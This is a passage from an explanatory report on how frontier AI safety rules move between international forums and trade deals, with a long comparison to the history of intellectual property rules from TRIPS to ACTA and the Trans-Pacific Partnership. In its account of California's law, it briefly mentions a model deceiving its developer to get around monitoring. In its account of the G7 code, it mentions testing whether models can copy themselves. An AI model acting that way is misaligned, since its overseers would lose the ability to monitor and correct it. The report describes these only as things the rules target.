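# How frontier AI safety rules move between international forums, trade agreements and bilateral deals

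## What counts as a frontier AI safety rule, and who can make one internationally?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that develop them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States and Zhipu in China. A safety rule is any norm, voluntary or binding, on how those companies test, secure, report on, release or pause their models. No single body makes these rules worldwide. Governments negotiate them in several forums: the United Nations, the G7 and the OECD (both groups of mostly rich economies), a series of AI summits, trade agreements and bilateral talks. Developers also take part in some of these negotiations. The forums overlap, so a government or company that expects a poor result in one can try another, and the rule may change as it moves between them.

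### The frontier, and four kinds of rule

Definitions of frontier AI differ. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a public database's copy of pledges that sixteen companies made around a summit in South Korea, defines it as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, held in the same database as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead sets a fixed threshold. It defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company can check before training whether a model will exceed a fixed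 threshold, but it can't check in advance how the model will compare with rivals' models. Because a fixed threshold can become outdated, the Act requires a state department to advise every year on whether the definitions still fit the frontier.

California's statute puts much of the same content as the Seoul pledges into law. Although California is not an international forum, comparing the two texts shows how vague or precise a safety rule can be.

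Testing before release is one example. The Seoul companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack the model to find dangerous behaviour. The California Act requires large developers to publish, by the time they release a model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

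The two texts differ widely on incident reporting. A developer in California has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Critical safety incidents include a theft of model weights that leads to injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The Seoul signatories promised to "work toward information sharing" but accepted no deadline.

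A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, copied the model. Rules on weight security therefore resemble rules on guarding a dangerous material. The companies that made commitments in Seoul promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders. California requires large developers to describe publicly how they protect unreleased weights.

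Published conditions for pausing are the most demanding kind of rule. In the Seoul text, each company agrees to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation keeps the risk below them. The companies set those thresholds themselves, with input from their governments "as appropriate". California's provisions on safety frameworks (developers' published policies on which capabilities trigger which safeguards) call for thresholds and mitigations but do not directly require developers to stop. However, a large developer must comply with its published framework, so if it includes a pause condition, it is legally required to follow it. It can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

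### Binding law and soft law

Soft law means written commitments, such as principles, codes and declarations, that are not legally binding. The Seoul pledges are soft law. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new AI bodies, observe that such norms are looser and harder to enforce than binding ones but can still carry force. That force varies widely. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, yet Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, found that fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency on putting it into practice. By contrast, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the California Act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into duties that authorities can enforce. Because soft law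 can later become binding, governments and companies have good reason to fight over its wording.

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A state signs the treaty, then ratifies it under its own constitutional procedure, and only ratification makes it a full party. A treaty can therefore be signed but never take effect. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reported that the organisation's 46 member states had negotiated the text with the EU and 11 non-member countries. According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, the convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of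 Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU.

The first AI treaty that is binding in form does not yet bind anyone as a party. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) summarises an analysis by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls this "expressive hard law" because governments gain the reputational benefit of signing while delaying the obligations. Signing has some legal effect, since general treaty law forbids a signatory to defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime. Entry into force would also create a Conference of the Parties to interpret the convention and monitor its application, though that body could not punish anyone. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions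 for most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effect. These exemptions are a major gap for frontier AI, because nearly all its developers are private companies.

### How many countries, and what happens after a breach

An agreement is multilateral if it is open to most or all countries, plurilateral if a limited group makes it, and bilateral if it has two parties. UNESCO's Recommendation is multilateral, while the AI summits are plurilateral. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) counts 28 nations behind the decisions of the first summit, held in the United Kingdom in November 2023. At the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier models, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The United States and China made a bilateral agreement in September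 2026 to create a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The number of parties does not determine whether an agreement is legally binding. UNESCO's Recommendation has the widest membership but is not binding, and two governments can bind each other by treaty.

Unlike declarations, trade agreements rest on reciprocal concessions, which each government can withdraw if the other breaks its promise. For example, one government might cut its tariff on cars in return for the other accepting stricter patent rules. Trade agreements usually also provide for dispute settlement. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a government that believes another has broken its obligations first asks for consultations. If 60 days of talks fail, it can ask for a panel of independent experts to rule on the case. A losing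 government gets a reasonable period to change its law. If it doesn't, and the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the winner may ask the WTO for permission to suspend concessions, usually by raising tariffs, up to the value of the trade harm. For example, if a breach cost exporters $100 million a year, the winner could retaliate by roughly the same amount. In some circumstances, it may retaliate in a different sector from the one in dispute.

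The WTO's system for settling disputes is weaker than it once was. Its appeal court lost its quorum in December 2019, after the United States had blocked new appointments, and it now has no judges. A government that loses before a panel can therefore stall the case by appealing. Even so, a state that ignores a summit declaration faces nothing comparable, though other governments can complain.

The table below compares the main forums, and two of its entries are recent or little known. The OECD has run an expert survey and a public consultation on thresholds for advanced AI, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a discussion among regulators, developers and engineers from the nuclear and aviation industries. China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI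 Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*), and the founding agreement dates from 16 July 2026. Its founders include Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan (Xinhua, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*).

| Forum | Members | Legal force | Means of enforcement | Output on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | About 40 countries, mostly high-income | Soft | Peer pressure, published reviews | AI principles (2019); consultation on risk thresholds |
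| G7 | Seven countries, with the EU taking part | Soft | Reputation | Hiroshima code of conduct for developers (2023) |
| Council of Europe | 46 countries; others may join its AI treaty | Binding on parties once in force | Conference of the Parties, without sanctions | Framework Convention on AI (2024), not in force |
| AI summits | Varies: 28 countries in 2023, 27 at Seoul in 2024 | Soft | Reputation | Company commitments; plan for shared risk thresholds |
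| United Nations | 193 countries | Assembly resolutions soft; treaties bind their parties; Security Council decisions can bind all | Security Council sanctions, subject to five vetoes | A scientific panel; no binding rule |
| WAICO | 29 founding signatories | Founded by agreement between states; force of any later rules unclear | None reported | None reported |
| WTO and regional trade agreements | Over 160 members in the WTO; two or more in other agreements | Binding | Dispute panels, then retaliation | No safety rule; source-code clauses in some regional agreements |
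| Bilateral deals | Two | Often soft | Whatever each side can withhold, such as tariff cuts or chips | US–China channel for AI incidents (2026) |

As the last two columns show, the forums that have written the most about frontier models have little except reputation to enforce it with. Trade agreements can be enforced with tariffs, but what they contain on the subject is mainly the source-code clause, which forbids governments to demand a company's source code, and sometimes its algorithms, as a condition of market access. That clause limits regulators. Anyone who wants an enforceable safety rule has to either put safety requirements into trade agreements or give the forums a way to enforce theirs.

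### Four terms for moving a rule

Forum shopping means choosing the existing forum likely to give the preferred outcome. A government that wants common testing guidelines but expects years of argument among 193 states at the UN can take the proposal to a summit of 27 states instead.

Forum shifting is when a government moves the making of a rule to another forum in order to change the rule. Roberts and colleagues note that states that had not helped draft earlier Council of Europe conventions refused to ratify them and pushed for a UN-led process. On cybercrime, this push led to a separate UN convention, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024.

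Regime shifting is the legal scholar Laurence Helfer's term for forum shifting between bodies of international law. Developing countries did this when they moved their dispute over drug patents from trade law to the World Health Organization and the UN's human rights bodies.

A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no agreed ranking among them. Canada, for instance, belongs to the OECD and the G7 and has signed the Council of Europe's convention, while the Canadian developer Cohere has signed the Seoul commitments. Nothing establishes which of the resulting commitments would prevail if two conflicted.

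Klein and Patrick see advantages in such an arrangement for AI because governments can adjust who takes part to suit each problem and make progress without waiting for a treaty. They also name forum shopping as one of its drawbacks, since a country dissatisfied with one institution can go to another or found a rival. There is disagreement over whether governments should centralise AI governance, and CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues for embracing fragmentation.

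### A sum for choosing a forum

A simple calculation shows why a government might pass over the forum with the most members. Suppose that it wants a particular safety rule, for example mandatory testing before release, and asks what each forum is worth to it:

worth = chance of adoption × share of frontier development covered × compliance

In an example with invented numbers, a UN treaty might have a 10% chance of adoption and cover 100% of frontier development, while a deal between the two leading powers might have a 50% chance and cover 90%. Compliance might be 50% under either agreement.

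| Forum (all figures invented) | Chance of adoption | Share covered | Compliance | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN treaty | 10% | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| Two-power deal | 50% | 90% | 50% | 22.5% |

The two-power deal scores four and a half times as high as the UN treaty, and this result is fairly robust. Perfect compliance would raise the treaty's score only to 10%. At 50% compliance, the treaty would need a 45% chance of adoption to match the deal. Compliance with the deal could fall to about 11% before the treaty matched it. Universal membership adds little here because frontier development is so concentrated. Roberts and colleagues similarly argue, without numbers, that an agreement among China, the EU and the United States may be enough to mitigate the key risks.

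This calculation assumes that the government wants the rule. For a government that would prefer no rule, the ranking is reversed, and the UN becomes the attractive forum for the proposal. A government's support for a universal treaty is therefore weak evidence that it wants what the treaty would require.

It also multiplies the three factors as if they were independent. The 100% for the UN treaty holds only if the countries with frontier developers ratify it. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* compares a possible UN treaty on AI with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. An AI treaty like that would count as adopted but cover almost nothing. The 90% for the two-power deal could also shrink. Tshilidzi Marwala, who heads the United Nations University, warns in the university's *The AI Governance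 Arbitrage* that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may move their work to a laxer one.

Different forums would also produce different rules. The 2026 record of the two leading powers, the United States and China, offers little evidence on this point. Their presidents left the details of the incident channel for a November meeting in Shenzhen, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety as rogue bots and Nvidia scandal* (2026). The Chinese account of their talks promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That may well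 be worth having, but it does not require any developer to test a model or report an incident. If a deal is easy to reach because it requires little, a 50% chance of adoption overstates its value.

The score's largest omission is the views of the excluded states. A two-power deal scores 22.5% whether the other 191 UN members welcome it or resent it, although their citizens would be exposed to the same models and accidents. Roberts and colleagues put "legitimacy questions aside" when they remark on how much agreement a few powers could reach, but those questions are substantial. Excluded governments would probably have asked for different rules. Klein and Patrick suggest that prominent AI initiatives have focused more on dangers than benefits partly because they underrepresent the Global South, where policy debate has concentrated on what AI could do for development. If excluded states refuse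 to join or set up their own forum, the score could reflect that as lower compliance or coverage, but no estimate of compliance can measure whether excluding them is fair.

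## How did intellectual property rules move between forums, and why?

Intellectual property law gives inventors, authors and brand owners exclusive rights through patents, copyright and trademarks. The international rules on these rights have moved between forums repeatedly since the 1980s. Rich countries and their companies moved the rules from a UN agency into trade law. Developing countries responded through health, farming, biodiversity and human rights bodies, and rich countries then turned to smaller trade agreements.

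### From a UN agency to the trade talks

Before 1995, the main forum was the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that administers the Paris Convention on patents and trademarks and the Berne Convention on copyright. The Paris Convention let each country decide which inventions to patent and for how long. India and Brazil granted patents on ways of making drugs but not on the drugs themselves, so a local firm could legally copy a foreign medicine if it found another way to make it. A government could sue another at the International Court of Justice for breaching the convention, but none ever did.

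Developing countries wanted even looser rules. They sought to revise the Paris Convention to give countries more room to limit patents and grant compulsory licences, which let someone make a patented product without the owner's consent (Sell 2010, *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy*). Rich countries came to the talks to block any weakening and ended up demanding stronger protection. The talks had failed by 1985.

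The United States had already failed to secure a code against counterfeit goods in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO. Makers of branded goods, starting with Levi Strauss, lobbied for the code near the end of a GATT round that closed in 1979, but this was too late, and too few governments backed them.

Most of the change over the next few years was in American law. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allowed the president to retaliate against countries that violated US trade rights. In 1984, after heavy lobbying, Congress made weak intellectual property protection a ground for retaliation under that section and for withdrawing tariff preferences from developing countries. The companies had good access to the officials who would use these powers. Edmund Pratt, the chief executive of Pfizer, chaired the business committee that advised the president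 on trade negotiations.

The companies disagreed about which forum to use, though. Drug and agricultural chemical firms wanted other countries to pass new patent laws and thought a multilateral agreement would help. Film, music and book companies mostly wanted countries to enforce the copyright laws they already had. They preferred bilateral threats under Section 301, which had worked, and feared that a large negotiation would trade their interests away. The office of the US Trade Representative, which negotiates for the president, held several reportedly testy meetings with them. They finally agreed to back a multilateral deal on condition that the office also kept using Section 301.

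In early 1986 the Trade Representative, Clayton Yeutter, told Pratt and John Opel of IBM that European and Japanese officials felt no pressure from their own industries, and that there would be no deal without Europe, Japan and Canada. Pratt and Opel enlisted fellow chief executives to form the Intellectual Property Committee, whose thirteen members included Pfizer, Merck, IBM, General Electric, Monsanto and Warner Communications. The committee lobbied business federations in Europe and Japan, and in 1988 the three groups published a joint outline of the agreement they wanted, with minimum standards, enforcement procedures and dispute settlement.

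India and Brazil held out until 1989, arguing that the subject belonged at WIPO. Sell explains their retreat in terms of a "reversion point", which is what a government is left with if talks fail. The two countries had assumed that failure would leave WIPO in charge. But in 1988 Congress created "Special 301", which required the Trade Representative to name the worst offenders on intellectual property every year and investigate them quickly. The United States then targeted India, Brazil and Thailand. If the trade talks failed, they now faced more American sanctions, whereas a multilateral agreement could at least set rules to restrain those sanctions.

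The trade round also offered developing countries something in return. Governments had to accept nearly all of its agreements as one package, so a country that refused the intellectual property text would also lose the promised access for its textiles and farm goods. A government choosing on cost alone would accept if:

cost of the rule − gains from the rest of the package < cost of no deal

A threat of sanctions and an offer of market access can together persuade a country to accept stronger patents when neither would be enough alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that stronger patents would cost a country $100 million a year in higher medicine prices, that textile access is worth $40 million, and that American sanctions would cost $80 million. The country signs because the net cost of accepting is $60 million, which is less than the cost of the sanctions. Without the threat of sanctions,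 it would refuse to take on that $60 million cost. Without textile access, it would also refuse, since the patents would cost $100 million and the sanctions only $80 million.

The result was the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights, or TRIPS, which took effect with the WTO in 1995. It requires members to grant patents lasting at least 20 years from filing in nearly all fields of technology, including medicines. All members except the least developed countries had to comply by 2005.

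TRIPS added new rules and also changed how existing ones were enforced. Elsig, Lee and colleagues point out in *Connecting regimes* that TRIPS obliges WTO members to comply with most of the Berne Convention and parts of other WIPO treaties. Governments could therefore use WTO panels and trade retaliation to enforce standards that many of them had treated as close to optional.

Sell argues that the effort succeeded in 1994, after similar ones failed in 1979 and 1985, because new domestic laws turned access to the United States market into a specific threat. She rejects the common explanation that large markets get their way, since the United States had a huge market all along and still lost twice. She also notes that many developing countries sent negotiators with little expertise in the subject, some of whom did not understand what they were signing. Her evidence leaves one alternative explanation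 open.

After the debt crisis of the 1980s, many developing countries relied more on exports, which would have made the same American threat more frightening than in 1979.

### The counter-move into health, seeds, biodiversity and human rights

Developing countries couldn't reopen TRIPS on their own, since the WTO works by consensus. With allied campaign groups, they took intellectual property to four other areas of international law. This move was Helfer's original case of regime shifting. According to Elsig and colleagues, developing countries chose these forums because the norms there were closer to what they wanted, the United States and the EU had less influence (the United States never ratified the biodiversity convention), and campaign groups could take part more easily.

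Developing countries used meetings of the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity to oppose patents on plants and traditional remedies taken without permission. The convention recognises states' sovereign rights over their genetic resources and calls for fair sharing of the benefits from using them. A 2010 protocol added detailed duties on consent and benefit-sharing.

In 2001, members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted a treaty that created a shared pool of crop varieties. Anyone who takes seeds from the pool may not claim intellectual property rights that limit access to those seeds in the form received. Plant breeders can still seek rights over what they develop from the seeds, and governments have argued ever since about how much modification is needed to qualify.

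The health and human rights bodies produced non-binding texts. In 1999 the World Health Organization's members asked it to study how trade agreements affect access to medicines, and in 2000 a UN human rights sub-commission declared that TRIPS could conflict with human rights, including the right to health. These texts didn't amend TRIPS, but they gave its opponents official support for arguments that trade negotiators had been able to ignore.

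Developing countries then brought those arguments back to the WTO. Two events in 2001 helped them. In April, 39 drug companies dropped a widely condemned lawsuit against South Africa over a law meant to make medicines cheaper. That autumn, after the anthrax attacks, American officials themselves threatened to override Bayer's patent on an antibiotic. In November, WTO ministers meeting in Doha adopted the Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health.

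The Doha Declaration mostly settled how to read the existing TRIPS text. It confirmed that each country may decide the grounds for compulsory licences and what counts as a national emergency. It gave the least developed countries until 2016 to introduce drug patents, a deadline that members later extended. It also directed negotiators to help countries with no drug industry, which had little use for compulsory licences because they couldn't make the drugs themselves and TRIPS limited exports from countries that could.

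WTO members agreed on an export mechanism in 2003 and made it a permanent amendment in 2017. A Canadian company used it to ship an HIV drug to Rwanda in 2008, but hardly anyone has tried to use it since. The declaration's larger effect was probably political, because rich governments found it harder to claim that an ordinary compulsory licence broke WTO rules.

Developing countries also gained ground at WIPO. Talks there on a stronger patent treaty stopped in 2006, and members adopted a Development Agenda the following year (Morin and Thériault 2018, *How Trade Deals Extend the Frontiers of International Patent Law*). Rich countries now faced organised opposition in both forums with worldwide membership.

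### Down to smaller agreements

They responded by negotiating with fewer countries at a time. *TRIPS Was Never Enough* (Sell, 2011) calls this "vertical forum shifting", because the rules move down from the multilateral level to regional, plurilateral and bilateral agreements. Obligations that go beyond TRIPS are known as TRIPS-plus.

The United States led the shift to trade agreements. In 2002 Congress authorized President George W. Bush to negotiate agreements that Congress would approve or reject without amendment, and asked for TRIPS-plus protection in them. The agreements that followed with Australia, Morocco, Bahrain, Central America, Colombia, Peru and Panama contain the strongest patent clauses that Morin and Thériault found. A small country negotiating alone with the United States had no coalition behind it and wanted access to the American market.

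Companies and governments pushed for tougher enforcement through other forums as well as bilateral agreements. Sell (2008) lists several that they used at the same time, including Interpol, a World Health Organization task force on counterfeit medicines and a WIPO committee. If they were defeated in one forum, they could still pursue tougher enforcement in the others.

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was the most ambitious of these efforts. The United States, the EU, Japan and eight other countries negotiated it between 2008 and 2010, outside the WTO and WIPO and without China, India or Brazil. It called for stronger border seizures, damages and criminal penalties, and for enforcement against online copying.

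Negotiators kept drafts secret for much of that time, and *ACTA as a New Kind of International IP Lawmaking* reports that some members of the European Parliament were angry that they were not consulted before the talks concluded. The EU could not join ACTA without the Parliament's consent. After street protests across Europe, the Parliament rejected ACTA on 4 July 2012 by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. The agreement needed six ratifications to take effect, and only Japan ratified it.

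The Trans-Pacific Partnership, which twelve countries signed in 2016, was a full trade agreement, so countries could offer market access in exchange for stricter rules. Dreyfuss (2017) attributes its intellectual property chapter partly to its supporters' belief that property rights raise welfare and that other countries would come to find the model attractive.

The United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership in January 2017. The other eleven countries kept most of the agreement but suspended 22 provisions, eleven of them in the intellectual property chapter. Those eleven included patents for new uses of known products, longer patent terms to make up for delays, protection for drug companies' test data, and copyright lasting 70 years after an author's death. Morin and Thériault conclude that the remaining countries had accepted such clauses mainly because the United States insisted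 on them. Had these countries been convinced that the clauses were good policy, they would have had little reason to suspend them.

### How the ratchet works

Critics of TRIPS-plus clauses describe them as a ratchet because each new agreement can raise a country's level of intellectual property protection but rarely lowers it.

1. **TRIPS sets a floor.** Its first article lets members give more protection than it requires, but not less. A bilateral agreement can therefore add obligations without breaching it.
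2. **One country accepts a higher standard.** Morocco, for example, promised the United States to extend patents when its patent office takes too long.
3. **The benefit spreads to owners from other countries.** Under the most-favoured-nation rule in TRIPS, an advantage that a member gives to one country's nationals must go to the nationals of all WTO members. German and Japanese patent owners can claim the longer term in Morocco too, although their governments gave nothing for it.
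4. **The higher standard becomes the new starting point.** Once Morocco has changed its law, accepting the same clause in an agreement with someone else costs it very little, and it has less reason to oppose that clause in multilateral talks.

The third step is unusual in trade law. If two countries cut tariffs on each other's cars in a free trade agreement, GATT doesn't require them to offer the lower tariff to other countries. TRIPS has some narrow exemptions but no general exception for new free trade agreements.

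Because every agreement sets a minimum, a country that has signed several must meet the highest:

required protection = max(TRIPS, agreement 1, agreement 2, …)

If a country is bound by TRIPS, which requires 20 years of patent protection, and by two other agreements that require 21 and 22 years (the 21 and 22 are invented figures), it must provide at least 22 years. Joining another agreement can raise that minimum but not lower it. The minimum can fall only if an agreement is amended or the country leaves one.

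The most-favoured-nation rule obliges Morocco to treat all foreign owners alike, but it doesn't oblige Kenya or India to copy Morocco's law. They take on the higher standard only if they sign their own agreements or choose to change their laws. The ratchet is therefore much weaker across the world than within a country that has signed.

Intellectual property rules can be dropped from one trade agreement and sometimes return in another. Canada no longer had to adopt a 70-year copyright term under the Pacific agreement once that clause was suspended, but it accepted the same term in its new trade agreement with the United States and Mexico, and changed its law at the end of 2022. The 2018 text of that North American agreement also guaranteed ten years of data protection for biologic drugs, but Democrats in the US House of Representatives had that clause removed before they would approve the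 agreement.

### What the counts of TRIPS-plus clauses show

Estimates of how common these clauses are vary with what researchers count. Morin and Thériault, who looked only at patents, searched more than 600 trade agreements concluded between 1947 and 2017 for eight kinds of clause. They found significant TRIPS-plus provisions in 52 agreements, or fewer than 9%. Only three of the 52 date from before 2000.

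| Patent clause going beyond TRIPS | Agreements containing it |
|---|---|
| Longer patents to compensate for official delays | 42 |
| Fewer grounds for revoking a patent | 21 |
| Patents on plants | 18 |
| A 12-month grace period after an inventor discloses an invention | 17 |
| Patents on new uses of known products | 8 |
| Limits on importing patented goods first sold elsewhere | 8 |
| Patents on animals | 7 |
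| Fewer grounds for compulsory licences | 4 |

As the last row shows, very few agreements directly cut back the freedom to grant compulsory licences that the Doha Declaration had confirmed. Governments mostly made patents last longer instead. But the count leaves out rules on test data, which can indirectly prevent a licence from being used. If a regulator is not allowed to rely on the original company's trials, a generic producer with a licence may still be unable to get its drug approved.

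*Mapping the New Frontier of International IP Law* (Morin and Surbeck, 2019) records 90 types of intellectual property provision in 126 agreements signed between 1991 and 2016. Strong TRIPS-plus provisions were more common in agreements that covered more subjects, in those between partners of unequal economic weight, and in those whose partners had stronger domestic intellectual property law. *Intellectual Property Rights and Preferential Trade Agreements* (Elsig and Surbeck, 2016) likewise found the most ambitious provisions in agreements that included the United States or were between rich and developing countries.

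These patterns are consistent with powerful countries imposing their rules, but they would also appear if weaker countries were trading patent protection for market access on terms they thought fair. Some legal scholars think critics of TRIPS-plus clauses have been too harsh. Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller (2024), in *Charting the Course*, respond to an article defending these clauses and add support for a more nuanced view of them. To settle the argument, researchers would need to know what each country gained from the whole agreement and what it then paid for medicines, which counts of clauses don't show.

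In a study for the WTO, Valdés (2014) found moderate or high intellectual property standards in slightly less than half of the regional agreements he sampled. The wording of the strictest agreements clustered around three hubs: the United States, the EU and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). Morin and Thériault name the same three as the driving forces behind the spread of these rules. They also found few TRIPS-plus clauses in agreements between developing countries, as one would expect if stricter rules depend on a powerful partner pushing for them.

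Elsig and colleagues instead studied which international treaties trade agreements cite. They coded nearly 500 agreements from 1992 to 2018 and graded each reference to TRIPS from 0 (none) to 3 (acceptance of all its present and future obligations). They also counted references to WIPO treaties and to texts that developing countries favour, such as the biodiversity convention and the Doha decisions. They used a country's income from royalties and licences, as a share of its economy, to measure how much it wants strong protection.

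In a conference draft, Elsig, Kim and colleagues (2024) reported that higher royalty income was associated with more or stronger references to TRIPS and WIPO treaties in four of five statistical models. The models controlled for democracy, the depth of the agreement and the year. These references were especially common in agreements between rich and developing countries. Influential developing countries also got their preferred texts into such agreements, though in weaker language on average.

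A reference to TRIPS does not by itself raise protection above TRIPS, so this study is better evidence of how governments link forums than of how strict the rules became. The wording of a reference to another treaty can still matter a great deal. In a 2012 agreement with the EU, Colombia promised to join a trademark treaty within ten years, while Peru promised only to make "all reasonable efforts" to do so.

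### When shifting worked and when it failed

Scholars have studied these episodes partly because they were dramatic, and nobody has a comparable record of the moves that governments considered and dropped. The conditions below are therefore hypotheses that fit a handful of cases.

The strongest pattern is that countries accepted intellectual property rules when refusing would have hurt their trade with the United States. American sanctions made it expensive to refuse TRIPS, and countries that refused the rules in bilateral deals risked losing access to the American market. When the United States left the Pacific agreement, the remaining members no longer had that reason to accept the clauses, and they dropped them within a year or so. ACTA was weak because it offered no tariff cuts to the large developing countries whose conduct its backers most wanted to change, and those countries weren't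 in the negotiations, where they could have been pressed.

Opposition at home could defeat even a powerful government. Sell found no well-organised American opposition to the intellectual property agenda during the talks that produced TRIPS, so US negotiators did not have to weaken their proposals beforehand. By 2012, internet users and campaign groups had come to see such agreements as their concern, and the European Parliament had the power to stop one. The secrecy that had made ACTA easier to negotiate then made it harder to ratify.

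Moving to another forum worked best for developing countries when they used it to prepare for a return to the WTO. They found arguments and allies in the health and human rights bodies, but they made their gain on medicines only when WTO members agreed to it, because the binding rule was a WTO rule. Blocking new rules was easier than creating them. A determined group could stall a patent treaty at WIPO, but the delay gave the United States and Europe a reason to negotiate elsewhere.

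Developing countries took far longer to establish a rule of their own. In 1999, Colombia proposed at WIPO that patent applicants should have to disclose where they obtained genetic resources, but WIPO's members did not adopt a treaty requiring this until May 2024.

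## What have the OECD, the G7, the Council of Europe and the AI summits asked of frontier developers?

Negotiators at the OECD, the G7, the Council of Europe and the AI summits borrowed heavily from one another's texts. They asked developers to test, secure and report on their models, but compliance was almost always voluntary. The only treaty among these texts, the Council of Europe's, lets each government decide how to deal with private companies.

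### The OECD's principles and its definition of AI

The OECD's members adopted a Recommendation on AI in May 2019, the first intergovernmental text on the subject. Its five principles for anyone who develops or runs AI systems cover wellbeing, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. It also makes five recommendations on national policy. Under the safety principle, systems should be robust and secure throughout their lives. When governments revised the text in 2024, they added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

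*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) describes the Recommendation as a political commitment. Governments that adopt it promise their best efforts, but companies have no direct duties under it. All 38 OECD members have adopted it, along with the EU and about ten other countries.

In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its AI principles, the G20 adopted principles based on the same text. China, Russia and India belong to the G20 but not to the OECD, so they endorsed principles they had not negotiated. India had spent years in the 1980s trying to keep patent rules out of trade law, but no government put up similar resistance to the AI principles, most likely because accepting them required so little. The G20's ready adoption of them is therefore weak evidence that they changed what any government or company did.

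The OECD's definition of an AI system has had more legal effect than its principles. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". That definition fitted chatbots badly, because they generate text and images and a model can pick up objectives in training that nobody wrote down. In November 2023 the OECD changed "human-defined objectives" to "explicit or implicit objectives" and added "content" to the list of outputs.

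EU legislators were then finishing the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and adopted almost the same wording to replace an earlier definition that relied on a list of programming techniques. The Council of Europe's treaty uses it too, and Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, notes how closely the treaty matches the Act on this point. California's frontier AI law uses a close variant.

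Hoxtell interviewed participants in the treaty talks and found that company representatives had argued for a narrow definition of AI in line with the OECD's, and for consistency with existing frameworks, so that they would not face conflicting obligations. A company that has worked out whether its product counts as AI under EU law has now mostly worked out whether it does under California law.

But the definition covers spam filters as well as frontier models, so legislators who want to regulate only frontier models need a second test. They haven't agreed on one. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

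### The G7's code, and how the OECD came to monitor it

The G7's leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. On 30 October they published a code of conduct with eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems.

Several of these actions overlap with California's law. Developers should test their models before and after release, using both outside testers and their own staff. They should check in particular whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, has offensive cyber capabilities, or can copy itself or train other models. They should publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do, watch for misuse and incidents after release, and share what they learn with governments and other developers. They should also protect model weights from theft, including by insiders, and publish their policies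 for managing risk. The remaining actions are less closely related to this kind of safety and include labelling AI-generated content, supporting technical standards, protecting personal data and using AI on problems such as climate change.

The code is vague about when developers should pause. The G7 told them not to build or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. But it didn't ask them to set a threshold in advance, and it didn't say who would decide when a risk had become substantial. It also didn't define an advanced system, except to say that the term includes the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and generative systems. A developer can therefore decide for itself whether the code applies.

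The G7 has no permanent staff, and a different country chairs it each year, so it needed another organisation to follow up on the code. It kept the political decision-making and gave the administration to the OECD, which has a secretariat and already ran expert groups on AI. This wasn't forum shifting, since nobody was trying to change the code by moving it.

After a trial in 2024, the OECD opened its reporting framework in February 2025. The framework is a questionnaire in seven parts:

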